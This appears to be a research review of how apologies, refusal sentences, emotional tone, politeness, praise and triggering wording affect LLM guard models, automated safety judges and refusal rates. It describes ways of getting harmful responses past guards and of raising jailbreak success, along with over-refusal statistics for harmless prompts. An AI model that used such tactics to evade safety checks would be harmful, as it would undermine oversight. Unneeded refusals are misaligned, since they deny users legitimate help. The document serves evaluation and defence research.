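A refusal changes what a response claims to do, while an apology mainly changes its tone. Feng and colleagues tested some of these parts separately. A bare apology made WildGuard miss 7% of the harmful responses. A refusal without an apology made it miss 21%, and adding an apology in front raised this to 38%, so the apology had a larger effect with a refusal than alone. A refusal that opened with a cheerful greeting and an offer of help made it miss 20%, about the same as the plain refusal. Friendliness therefore added nothing measurable, though the wording of the two refusals also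 differed in other ways.

The two guards trained on GR-Train had failure rates of 16% and 22%. Two guards trained on the Aegis2 dataset had rates of about 5%, close to their rates with the control sentences. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 safe responses, a mix of plain refusals, explanations of harm and offers of other help. This pattern fits the idea that the guards learned the shortcut from their training data, but they also differ in other ways. In three guard families with a smaller and a larger version, the smaller one was usually more vulnerable.

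Often, a guard no longer labelled a response harmful but still classified it as complying with a harmful request, not as a refusal. Feng and colleagues could check this because five of the guards also report whether a response is a refusal. When a sentence changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful, it also changed the refusal label from compliance to refusal in 62% of cases. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the figure was 19%.

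### Removing the shortcut by masking

To repair the guards, Feng and colleagues looked for the internal parts responsible for the shortcut and switched them off. They froze each guard's parameters and learned an on-or-off setting for every attention head, which carries information between words, and every neuron. For most guards they used 300 harmful responses whose label had changed when a refusal sentence was present, along with 150 ordinary examples. The quantity to minimise was

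L = 10 · L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 · L_sparse

M is the set of parts that stay on. L_correct is small when these parts reproduce the guard's normal, correct verdicts. L_shortcut is small when the remaining parts, 1 − M, reproduce its mistaken verdicts. L_sparse penalises assigning too many parts to the shortcut. After training, the researchers permanently disabled the parts in 1 − M.

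In WildGuard, this lowered the detection failure rate from 37.72% to 2.85%. Across seven guards, the average fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The repair also worked when the refusal sentence came in the middle or at the end of the response, although the training examples had it only at the start. It helped less in the two versions of GuardReasoner, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their rates fell from 21.71% to 11.70% and from 15.96% to 8.51%.

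The repair had little effect on ordinary detection. The average F1 score for detecting harm fell from 75.3% to 75.0% on the main test and rose on a second one. The five guards that label refusals recognised slightly fewer genuine refusals, 96.9% instead of 98.9%. A cruder version of the repair, which only disabled neurons, brought WildGuard's failure rate to zero, but it also cut the share of unaltered harmful responses that WildGuard caught from 67% to 30%. The failure rate fell partly because WildGuard had far fewer correct verdicts left to reverse.

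### Apologies and automated judges

The automated judges that score attacks can make similar mistakes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested how 11 language models compare the safety of two responses. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one began with an apologetic refusal, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time, and GPT-4o's net preference for it was 83 percentage points. Command R Plus was almost neutral, while the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

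The effect was much smaller when judges compared responses from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's responses raised that model's win rate by more than 2 points for eight of the 11 judges, and by 15 points at most. With Command R as the judge, the apology again had the opposite effect, lowering the win rate by 8 points. A friendly closing offer of further help changed the win rate by 2 points at most. As in the guard experiments, an apologetic refusal had a far larger effect than general friendliness. Because the apology included a statement of refusal, the test doesn't show the effect of regret alone.

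Measuring a judge's agreement with people did not reveal its bias toward apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that a judge can match the human labels by looking for apologies if most safe responses in the test set contain one. Combining the votes of three judges with different biases reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, separated tone from refusal more carefully. They took 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals, added fixed sentences before or after them, and gave the original and edited versions to eight judges. Most judges also scored the same text several times, to measure how often a verdict changes by chance. Adding a token refusal before a harmful response changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.5% by chance. It changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct "unsafe" verdicts.

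Additions that only changed the tone, such as disclaimers and expressions of ethical concern, had much less effect. Together they reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of those from the guard model Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% of those from any other language-model judge. Some additions made judges stricter. After a moralising final remark, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 harmful responses it had previously passed and still flagged all those it had caught before.

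The judge's instructions also matter. GPT-4o-mini's original grading prompt already instructed it to judge content rather than tone. Zhou and colleagues replaced this with a shorter prompt instructing it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content. With the new prompt, the token refusal reversed 1.7% of its correct verdicts, down from 19.9%.

Changing the style of a whole response can have a larger effect than adding a sentence. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses as lists, news reports or stories. Human annotators gave the rewrites almost exactly the same labels as the originals. HarmBench's judge missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form but 36% when they were rewritten as stories. WildGuard's misses rose from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more harmful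 responses, but it flagged more harmless ones. Only 50 of the responses were harmful, so each miss adds two percentage points to the miss rate.

### How judge errors distort attack success rates

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard formula for the rate that an imperfect judge reports. Applied to attack success, it is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true attack success rate and p is the reported one. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of harmful responses it labels harmful. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of harmless responses it labels harmless.

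Suppose two models both give harmful answers to 40% of harmful requests, and a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. If the first model answers plainly, the judge flags 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 41% of its responses. The second model apologizes before each harmful answer, and the judge misses a fifth of the harmful answers it would otherwise catch. This lowers its sensitivity to 76%, so it flags 0.76 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 33%. The second model appears safer by 8 percentage points, although the two are equally harmful.

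When q₁ and q₀ are known, researchers can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction because the raw rate is biased. But the correction needs error rates that apply to the responses being tested. If a researcher uses the 95% sensitivity from the plain model, the apologetic model's corrected rate is (0.334 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 32%, which is further from the true rate than the raw 33.4%. With the right sensitivity of 76%, the formula returns 40%.

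Judges can also overstate attack success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that of 6,642 responses one automated judge had marked as harmful, people judged only 1,437 harmful. Many of the responses came from attacks that make thousands of attempts, which gives a judge many chances to err. Four other judges, tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from this set, were on average only slightly better than chance. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording the grading prompt changed the harmful-response rate from a single judge by up to 24.2 percentage points.

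A judge's errors would distort comparisons between tones within one study less if they were equally common for every tone, but the tone of a request can affect the tone of the response. A model might offer a grieving user condolences and an apology before giving the harmful details. A judge that treats apologies as a sign of safety would miss some of these answers, and grief would appear to make the model refuse more. To detect this, researchers can have people label a sample of responses for each tone and check whether the judge's error rates differ. Zhou and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, in which researchers add fixed sentences to the responses and report how many verdicts change.

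## Words with bad connotations as a trigger for refusal

Apologies in responses mislead guard models and judges. In requests, the cue that researchers have studied most directly is triggering wording, words or phrases with openly negative or sensitive connotations that tend to set off a refusal. A model that relies on this cue should refuse some harmless requests that sound dangerous and answer some harmful ones that don't.

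### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

A user whose program has frozen might ask, "How can I kill a Python process?" This means making the operating system stop a running program written in the Python programming language, and a model should answer with a line or two of instructions. If the question were "How can I kill a person?", the model should refuse. A model that relied only on the word "kill" would treat both questions the same way and get one of them wrong.

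To build the *XSTest* test, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some questions use words with a second, dangerous meaning, such as "coke", or figures of speech such as "killing time". Others mention violence in a video game, ask for the definition of a crime or concern a historical atrocity. The researchers then made small edits to produce 200 harmful counterparts, so that the test could catch both refusals of harmless questions and answers to harmful ones.

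With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and partly refused another 22%. Without the system prompt, these figures fell to 14% and 16%. GPT-4 refused 6% outright. Mistral-7B refused under 1%, but it also answered most of the harmful questions. Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts too strongly to certain words because they appeared mostly in harmful requests during training. They couldn't check this against Llama 2's training data because Meta had not published it.

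For *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected over a thousand sensitive words, had GPT-4 write harmless questions containing them, and checked the results by hand. The resulting test, OKTest, has 300 questions. The seven models they tried refused between 7% (Mistral-7B) and 57% (Llama-2-13B) of them.

Researchers tested whether a word with bad connotations can cause a refusal when it has nothing to do with the question. They took ordinary factual questions, which none of the models refused, and replaced one random word in each with a variable that had an alarming name, such as "unethical". The prompt defined the variable as the original word, so the question kept its meaning. Llama-2-7B refused all of the questions in one dataset, and GPT-4 refused 10%. The odd format may have caused some of these refusals, and a comparison with harmless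 variable names would have helped to rule that out.

A further experiment looked inside Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. Shi and colleagues asked the models to classify XSTest questions as safe or unsafe, and estimated how much each word contributed to the verdict by multiplying its attention weight by the effect of a small change in that weight on the model's error:

I = | Σₕ Aₕ · ∂L/∂Aₕ |

Here Aₕ is the weight in attention head h and L is the error. A word such as "kill" had about the same importance in harmless questions as in harmful ones, which Shi and colleagues interpret as evidence of a shortcut. But importance, I, measures the size of a word's influence, not its direction. A model that understood the question about Python would also need to rely heavily on "kill", so the variable test is better evidence.

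### False refusals in recent models

Newer models have almost stopped making these mistakes on the two original tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave several public test sets to six commercial models in August 2026. Two other models judged each response, and Jordan counted it as a refusal only if both classified it as one. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused.

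| Model | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 0.3 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 1.0 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

On XSTest, 0.4% is one question. The table leaves out prompts that a provider's own filter stopped before the model finished replying. For Opus 5, the filter blocked another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard, so a user would have been refused on nearly a quarter of that test, mostly by the filter.

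OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject are newer and harder tests, and their high refusal rates don't necessarily come from triggering wording. Jordan found that most of the refused benchmark prompts asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. In 265 cases where a model had sometimes refused such a prompt, Jordan replaced it with a request for an explanation of the same topic. The model then answered every time in 263 of those cases, compared with about 29 expected by chance. A model that refused all requests on a forbidden topic would have kept refusing. The replacements also changed some of the wording, so the result doesn't rule out a role for particular words, but it suggests that these models respond largely to the kind of output a user requests.

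XSTest may also measure something narrower than false refusal in general. Röttger and colleagues warn that it can reveal specific weaknesses in a model but does not establish general strengths. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports no clear relation between models' results on XSTest and on a newer set of harmless borderline questions. In the newer set, questions about hate and discrimination had the most false refusals (16%), followed by sensitive historical and political topics (13%). Questions about illegal activities had only 3%, although they presumably contain many trigger words.

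### What else drives false refusals

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, compared several possible causes of refusal in one experiment. They gave 16 open-weight models three harmless tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. Most prompts asked how a particular kind of person, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, would answer. The experiment used 15 of these personas and nine prompt wordings. Because testing every combination would have taken too long, the researchers drew personas and wordings at random for each text.

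They measured the importance of each factor X by how far knowing its value shifts the refusal rate on average:

S(X) = averageₓ | P(refuse | X = x) − P(refuse) |

The choice of model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. On the offensiveness task, Llama-2-13B refused 87% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B refused 0.1% of the time. Averaged over the models, the refusal rate was 1.4% for the logic task, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. The texts in the offensiveness task include insults, so vocabulary may explain part of the difference between tasks, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of vocabulary from that of the task.

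Connotation doesn't easily explain the effect of the personas. Across models, the persona of a Black person drew the most refusals (15%), followed by a White person (12%), compared with 4% for "a man". "White" has no obviously bad connotation here. Some models may have learned to be wary of questions about race or of being asked to speak for a group. Models also refused more often when the prompt let them explain themselves than when it required one of the listed labels, although the texts came from the same pool.

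A stated profession can have a similar effect. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more harmless questions about criminal cases when the prompt mentioned a lawyer or a supreme court. Rewording the mention did not remove the effect. The model Apertus refused 34 of 200 questions about sexual offences with the original mention of a lawyer and 57 with a paraphrase. The paraphrases had the same length and style as the originals, which suggests that the claim of authority itself caused the effect.

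### Harmful requests with and without triggering wording

Researchers usually measure a model's safety with collections of harmful requests, and AdvBench and HarmBench are two of the most widely used. If these collections are full of triggering wording, a model could score well by reacting to the words. Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited both collections in *Intent Laundering*.

Golchin and Wetter first listed the most frequent words and phrases in the datasets. These included verbs such as "steal" and "hack", and phrases such as "without getting caught", which sound incriminating although each word is neutral. They argue that real wrongdoers are seldom so open about their intentions. That is plausible, but they compared the datasets with school mathematics problems, not with records of real misuse.

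To look for repetition, they converted each request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair:

sim(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-identical to at least one other, and at 0.99, over 11% were almost exact copies. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of the mathematics problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in its comparison sample.

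Repeated requests make a safety score look more precise than it is. When Golchin and Wetter kept only one request from each group of near-copies, using a threshold of 0.9, 207 requests remained in AdvBench. If a model has learned to refuse one common phrase, its score can count that dozens of times.

Golchin and Wetter then tested ten models on requests with the triggering wording removed, and refusals fell sharply in all of them. They conclude that the wording, more than the harmful intent, had caused the refusals.

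The experiment can't support that conclusion by itself, because the rewriting also moved requests into fictional settings, and the main results combine both changes. A model might answer a request about an invented world because it treats the request as a game, whatever the connotations of the words. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need four versions of each request, pairing the original or neutral wording with a real or fictional setting. If neutral wording lowered refusals just as much in the real setting, the researcher could attribute the drop to connotation.

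Phrases such as "without getting caught" are good evidence of intent, because they indicate that the user expects to be in trouble if discovered. A model that becomes more willing to answer once such a phrase is removed may be responding sensibly to weaker evidence, so a fall in refusals does not always reveal a spurious cue.

Changing a single word is a cleaner test. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) identified the word in each harmful request that contributed most to a model's refusal, then replaced it. Refusals fell, but the harmfulness of the responses rose by at most 0.04, as scored by the guard model GuardReasoner-8B. The study used small open-weight models, and the researchers describe the effects as modest. Replacing the word may also have made some requests less harmful, which would help explain why refusals fell more noticeably than harmfulness rose.

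Karne's comparison of blunt and indirect requests showed larger effects without fiction, but those requests differed in explicitness as well as vocabulary. The evidence therefore supports an effect of wording on refusal, but the connotations of individual words could account for much less of it than Golchin and Wetter's results suggest.

### Varying topic, requested act and detail separately

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested agents, which are language models that can take actions, such as fetching a web page, as well as write text. They gave the agents a harmful request and the address of a relevant page, varied the parts of the request one by one, and recorded whether the agents fetched the page.

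The researchers divided each of 147 harmful behaviours into a topic, a requested operation and a request for detail. In a request to write fake café reviews in full, the topic is fake reviews, the operation is writing them and "in full" is the request for detail. GPT-4o made eight versions of each request by applying every combination of three changes: replacing the topic with a neutral phrase, replacing the operation with one, and removing the request for detail. All eight versions had the same web address.

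Let ρ(A, B, C) be the share of requests for which the agent fetches the page, where A, B and C stand for topic, operation and detail. Each is 1 in its original form and 0 when neutral or absent. The effect of neutralising the operation is then

Δ_B = ¼ Σ [ρ(A, 0, C) − ρ(A, 1, C)]

with the sum running over the four combinations of A and C. Averaging in this way keeps the effect of the operation apart from those of topic and detail.

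Across seven open-weight models, neutralising the operation raised the fetching rate by 19 percentage points on average. Neutralising the topic raised it by 8, and removing the request for detail raised it by 7. The figures hardly changed when the researchers used only the 86 behaviours whose division into parts had passed an independent check.

Models varied widely around this average. The operation effect was 40 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 35 for Granite-3.1-8B and 32 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 3 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. For Mistral-7B it was −6, so this agent fetched the page slightly less often when the operation was neutral. In three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the operation again had the largest effect, between 23 and 51 points.

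As a control, the researchers kept the harmful topic and its web address but gave the user a benign goal, such as education, protection or checking facts. Six of the seven open-weight models fetched the page at least 99.7% of the time. Mistral-7B did so for 33% of the requests, in line with its generally low use of the tool. The harmful topic alone therefore can't explain why the other six fetched pages less often for harmful requests. Wording could still have had an effect, because a request with a protective goal also contains reassuring words.

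Nawal and colleagues are cautious about what caused the 19-point effect, because replacing the operation changes what the user asks for, how usable the answer would be, which words appear and sometimes how natural the sentence sounds. They call the result a contrast between components, not the isolated causal effect of a harmful operation, and recommend writing closely matched pairs of requests to separate these explanations.

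Golchin and Wetter tried to preserve the harmful purpose but changed the setting as well as the words. Nawal and colleagues kept the setting fixed but deliberately changed the purpose, so an agent that became more willing to act was often right to do so. The small topic effect is still evidence against the idea that models refuse mainly because a topic sounds bad, although fetching a page doesn't always mean complying. In a third of the cases where an agent fetched the page for a harmful request, it wrote a refusal in the same turn.

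### Neutral technical vocabulary

If alarming words make refusal more likely, dry professional language should make it less likely. Bugaud (2026) reports such a pattern in *Unpredictable Safety*, a study of five open-weight models. The study used 20 scenarios for each of seven kinds of wrongdoing, and a language model judged whether the responses gave substantive harmful help.

The models helped with 15% of requests about human trafficking and 86% of those about surveillance. Within worker abuse alone, the rate ranged from 0% for exploiting migrants to 84% for monitoring staff. Bugaud noticed that the requests the models helped with most often tended to describe the harm as an engineering or management problem, while those they helped with least often named a crime in plain terms.

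The comparison is weak evidence about vocabulary, because Bugaud did not write the same request with and without technical language. Exploiting migrants and monitoring staff are different acts, and many employers monitor staff legally. Bugaud points out that the areas with low rates also had dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies, at least in the United States. One person classified the framing of the requests after the results were in, and no human checked the judge's scores. Bugaud lists reactions to particular words as one of five possible explanations and says the study did not establish a mechanism.

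Commercial models gave far less help with the same scenarios. Bugaud accessed them through GitHub Copilot, which may add its own filters. GPT-4.1 helped with 35% of the requests in scientific fraud and surveillance, while Claude Opus 4.7 helped with 0.2% of requests on average. If technical vocabulary weakens refusal, its effect depends heavily on the model.

### Connotation and emotional tone

Individual words and phrases have connotations, while emotional tone is a property of the whole message. The two often match, but either can change without the other, as these harmless requests show.

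| Tone of the message | With a violent word | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?" | "Thanks so much for your help! How do I close this program?" |
| Unpleasant | "This wretched program froze again. How do I kill it?" | "I have asked three times already. Tell me how to close it." |

The first of these comes from XSTest. Mistral-7B refused it on the grounds that exploding could be dangerous, whereas a model with a tone shortcut would have answered because the question is affectionate. A model that reacts to single words might refuse both requests in the left-hand column and answer both in the right-hand column, however angry or cheerful the user sounds. Evidence that a model has one of these shortcuts is therefore not evidence that it has the other.

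A researcher cannot find the tone of a message by adding up the connotations of its words. "Nobody died, thank goodness" contains a grim word but expresses relief. A question about how to kill a Python process contains a violent verb but has almost no emotional tone. Tone also depends on punctuation, politeness, sentence length and what the user says about their own feelings.

Removing triggering wording usually makes a request more neutral rather than more pleasant. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that grim wording multiplies the odds of harm by 9, pleasant wording divides them by 9, and neutral wording doesn't change them. If a request's content gives odds of 1 to 2 (33%), grim wording raises them to 9 to 2 (82%), so a model with a cut-off at 50% refuses. With neutral wording, the probability stays at 33% and the model answers. Pleasant wording would lower the odds to 1 to 18 (5%),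 but the model's response would be the same as with neutral wording.

A drop in refusals after words with bad connotations are removed therefore can't show whether a cheerful tone would reduce refusals further. The technical requests in Bugaud's study have the same limitation, since engineering language is calm and impersonal rather than friendly. To find out whether a pleasant tone acts as a sign of harmlessness, researchers have to reword whole requests to convey different emotions, then compare the pleasant versions with neutral ones that contain no more triggering wording than the pleasant ones do.

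## What happens when the tone of a harmful request changes

In one of the broadest comparisons of this kind, Panda and Rai took 512 harmful requests from three public collections (MultiJail, JailbreakHub and HarmBench) and expressed each one in eleven tones. Four were hostile or critical: angry, threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive. The others were polite, flattering, compassionate, curious, fearful, mournful and pleading, so the comparison did not include a simply cheerful tone.

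Each request had two versions in each tone. The templated version kept the request word for word and surrounded it with fixed wording in that tone. For the contextualised version, GPT-4.1 rewrote the whole request. Sixteen models released between 2024 and mid-2025, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4, responded to the original requests and to both versions.

Attack success rose for every model, on every collection and with both methods. The largest increase, the 57 points in the paper's summary, came from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B. It gave harmful answers to 7% of the HarmBench requests in their original wording and to 64.5% after contextualised rewriting.

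### Eleven attempts against one

The 64.5% figure seems to be the share of requests for which at least one of eleven versions drew a harmful answer, not the success rate of fearful or polite requests. Panda and Rai don't define the count explicitly, but they write that "at least one linguistic style" could get past a refusal, and their numbers support this reading.

On HarmBench, attack success averages 19.8% across the 16 models for templated versions and 36.1% for contextualised ones. The paper also gives a separate rate for each of the eleven tones, and these average only 7.4%. (All three averages are calculated from the paper's tables.) The two higher figures are probably the share of requests for which at least one tone worked, since averages over the tones should be close to 7.4%.

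Eleven attempts will raise a success rate even if tone has no effect. If each version succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n versions succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5% and n is 11, this is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. So a model that gave harmful answers to 5% of requests, both in the original wording and in every tone, would appear to become 38 percentage points more vulnerable.

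If each attempt succeeded independently at the average rate of 7.4%, at least one of eleven attempts would succeed for about 57% of requests. The reported rates are lower, probably because a model that answers a request in one tone is more likely to answer it in another.

Because Panda and Rai compared eleven versions of each request with a single original, the 57-point rise combines the effect of tone with the effect of ten extra attempts. They ran the models at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from responses, so sending one version eleven times would have changed little. But any rewording can change a model's response, whatever its tone. A fair comparison would use eleven neutral paraphrases of each request and count a success if any of them worked.

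### Which tones drew more harmful answers

The separate rates for each tone avoid this problem. Panda and Rai also report how often a tone drew a harmful answer when the original wording had not. Subtracting this rate from the tone's total gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in both wordings. The table shows the results for HarmBench. The figure for the original wording is an unweighted average over the 16 models.

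| Tone | Harmful answers | Harmful in the original wording too | Harmful only in this tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 10.4% | | |
| Curious | 13.8% | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Fearful | 13.2% | 3.5% | 9.7% |
| Compassionate | 12.2% | 3.5% | 8.7% |
| Mournful | 9.8% | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| Polite | 7.8% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| Flattering | 7.3% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| Pleading | 4.7% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Angry | 4.4% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
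| Threatening | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Scolding | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Only the curious, fearful and compassionate versions drew harmful answers more often than the original wording, and by less than four percentage points. Polite and flattering versions drew them somewhat less often. Pleading and the four hostile or critical tones drew fewer than half as many harmful answers as the original.

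Every tone made some failed requests succeed and some successful ones fail. For 9.0% of all requests, the curious version succeeded where the original wording had failed. Only 4.8% succeeded with both wordings, so the curious versions lost more than half of the original successes. With so many changes in each direction, it is hard to tell how much of the small net gain comes from curiosity and how much from rewording in general.

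The comparison with the original wording also assumes that both sets of rates have the same denominator, which Panda and Rai do not state. The results on MultiJail look similar to those on HarmBench, with averages of 4.9% for the original wording, 6.9% for curious and fearful versions, and 3.2% for threatening ones. On JailbreakHub, however, the original wording averages 32.1% and no single tone exceeds 12.8%. A drop that large in every tone is suspicious, and Panda and Rai may have calculated the rates for separate tones differently. A different denominator would change the rates for all eleven tones by the same factor, so the order of the tones is more reliable than their position relative to the original wording.

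That order does not match how pleasant the tones are, since fearful and mournful requests drew more harmful answers than polite and flattering ones. A model that treated pleasant wording as a sign of harmlessness would have produced the opposite order. The low rates for the hostile tones fit such a rule, but they also fit a narrower rule that treats only hostility as a sign of harm.

In Panda and Rai's examples, the user only threatens to switch to a different model. Unlike a threat to hurt someone, this is weak evidence that the user means harm, so if it makes models refuse more, they are probably relying on a spurious cue. The cue happened to make the models safer in this experiment. It would cause false refusals of harmless requests, but Panda and Rai tested only harmful ones.

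Using GPT-4.1 as the judge adds some uncertainty. The model agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of 400 responses and missed harmful responses more often than it wrongly flagged harmless ones. All 400 responses were to requests in their original wording, so the check doesn't show whether the judge's errors vary with tone.

### Adding a sentence and rewriting a request

Part of the effect may come from changes to the request as well as its tone. In one of Panda and Rai's examples, the original request concerns the user's own plan and asks for several methods. The fearful version asks about what someone else might do, and most of the rewritten versions don't ask for several methods. A model that refuses the original but answers a rewrite may do so because the rewrite is less explicit or less demanding.

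Templated versions test the effect of tone more cleanly because they leave the request intact. They succeeded at least once for 19.8% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 36.1% for contextualised versions, which rewrite the request. Both methods used the same eleven tones and the same number of attempts, so rewriting had an effect beyond the choice of tone. It may have softened the requests or expressed the emotions more naturally. For Llama-3.3-70B, attack success was 10.5% with the original wording, 23.5% with templates and 63% with rewriting. For Grok 4, templates and rewriting had similar success rates, at 30.5% and 28.5%.

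Fixed phrases can even lower attack success. An informal test tried nine opening phrases on 440 harmful requests to six open-weight models, with 16 repetitions. The models were two sizes each of gpt-oss, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all from 2024 and 2025. Flattery, guilt and threats lowered compliance in all three families, by 13% to 41% of its starting level. Only an instruction to answer as an expert, which conveys very little emotion, reliably raised average compliance. It raised compliance by 18% in Llama and 40% in Qwen but lowered it by 30% in gpt-oss.

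Every phrase lowered gpt-oss's compliance by 28% to 41%, even one that only asked the model to be calm. For these models, adding a sentence seems to have mattered more than the sentence's tone.

These results are compatible with those from full rewriting. Adding a flattering sentence before a harmful request leaves the request as explicit as before, and the odd combination may look like manipulation. A full rewrite can make the request vaguer or add a harmless purpose. Karne's comparison of blunt and indirect requests showed that explicitness strongly affects refusal even when the user wants the same thing.

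In *The Emotional Baby Is Truly Deadly*, Xun, Jia and colleagues rewrote harmful requests to models that accept images, first adding an innocent-sounding justification and then emotional wording. Affectionate and irritable wording both raised attack success above the level reached with the justification alone. The rewrites combined emoji with other markers of emotion, so the results don't show what emoji contribute on their own.

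Speech allows a better-controlled comparison because a speaker can change the emotion without changing the words. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that safety varied substantially with the emotion in the voice, and that moderate emotion was often riskier than strong emotion.

### Politeness

The most striking results on politeness come from old models. Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional Manipulation Through Prompt Engineering Amplifies Disinformation Generation*, asked four OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 to write social media posts containing disinformation about topics such as vaccines and climate change. Their neutral prompt told the model to play a character who was willing to spread falsehoods. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a polite and an impolite version of this prompt. The researchers read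 the posts themselves and counted those that contained disinformation.

| Model | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 79% | 67% | 59% |
| davinci-003 | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 99% | 94% |

The three older models complied more often when requests were polite and less often when they were impolite, with the largest drop in GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 complied with nearly every request, and the small differences between tones were not statistically significant. Unlike Panda and Rai's results, these are consistent with models treating pleasant wording as a sign of harmlessness.

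The impolite version also added time pressure, so rudeness may not explain the whole drop. The experiment used only one polite and one impolite wording, and other wordings might have given different results.

A further test suggests that a stated purpose can outweigh politeness. The table's figures for the two newer models come from prompts that described the model only as an AI assistant. In other prompts, Vinay and colleagues described it as a helpful assistant to researchers fighting disinformation. This description almost eliminated the effect of tone on GPT-3.5-turbo, which produced disinformation for 96% of polite requests, 96% of neutral ones and 94% of impolite ones.

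Politeness makes little difference to how accurately somewhat newer models perform ordinary tasks. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout under different tones, and most of the differences were small and not statistically significant. This doesn't settle whether politeness still affects refusals, because tone can affect accuracy and refusal differently.

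### Praise

A large controlled experiment has tested the effect of praise on more recent models. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering, with requests about synthesizing six regulated drugs and chemicals. For each of seven principles of persuasion, it paired a prompt that used the principle with a control prompt of similar length, tone and context.

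Praise raised compliance from 19% to 26% across 18,000 conversations. The control prompts also contained an extra sentence, so the presence of one can't explain the increase. Some other principles had much larger effects. An appeal to shared identity raised compliance from 23% to 45%, and getting the model to answer a milder request first raised it from 47% to 83%. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a general ranking, since each principle's effect depended heavily on its wording.

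This result seems to conflict with the other findings on flattery, which lowered compliance in the informal test and did slightly worse than the original wording in Panda and Rai's. The difference may come from the choice of control, because those two tests compared flattery with the bare request, while Meincke and colleagues compared it with another framed prompt. Their data also include what appears to be a bare request, since the control in the published example for the milder-request principle is just the question. That control had a compliance rate of 47%, compared with 26% for the prompts with praise and 19% for their controls. The prompts with praise and their controls also gave the model a role to play, so the added sentence isn't the only difference from the bare question. Praise can therefore raise compliance relative to other framings and still do worse than simply asking.

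The choice of substances also affects the size of the result. After a pilot, Meincke and colleagues kept only substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The likelihood-ratio calculations showed that a cue such as tone should matter most for borderline requests like these. Praise would probably have less effect on requests that the models almost always refuse.

Sometimes the models identified the tactic in their written reasoning, with remarks such as "The user is trying to butter me up". Models that notice the praise could discount it, but on average they still complied more often when a request included praise than when it didn't.

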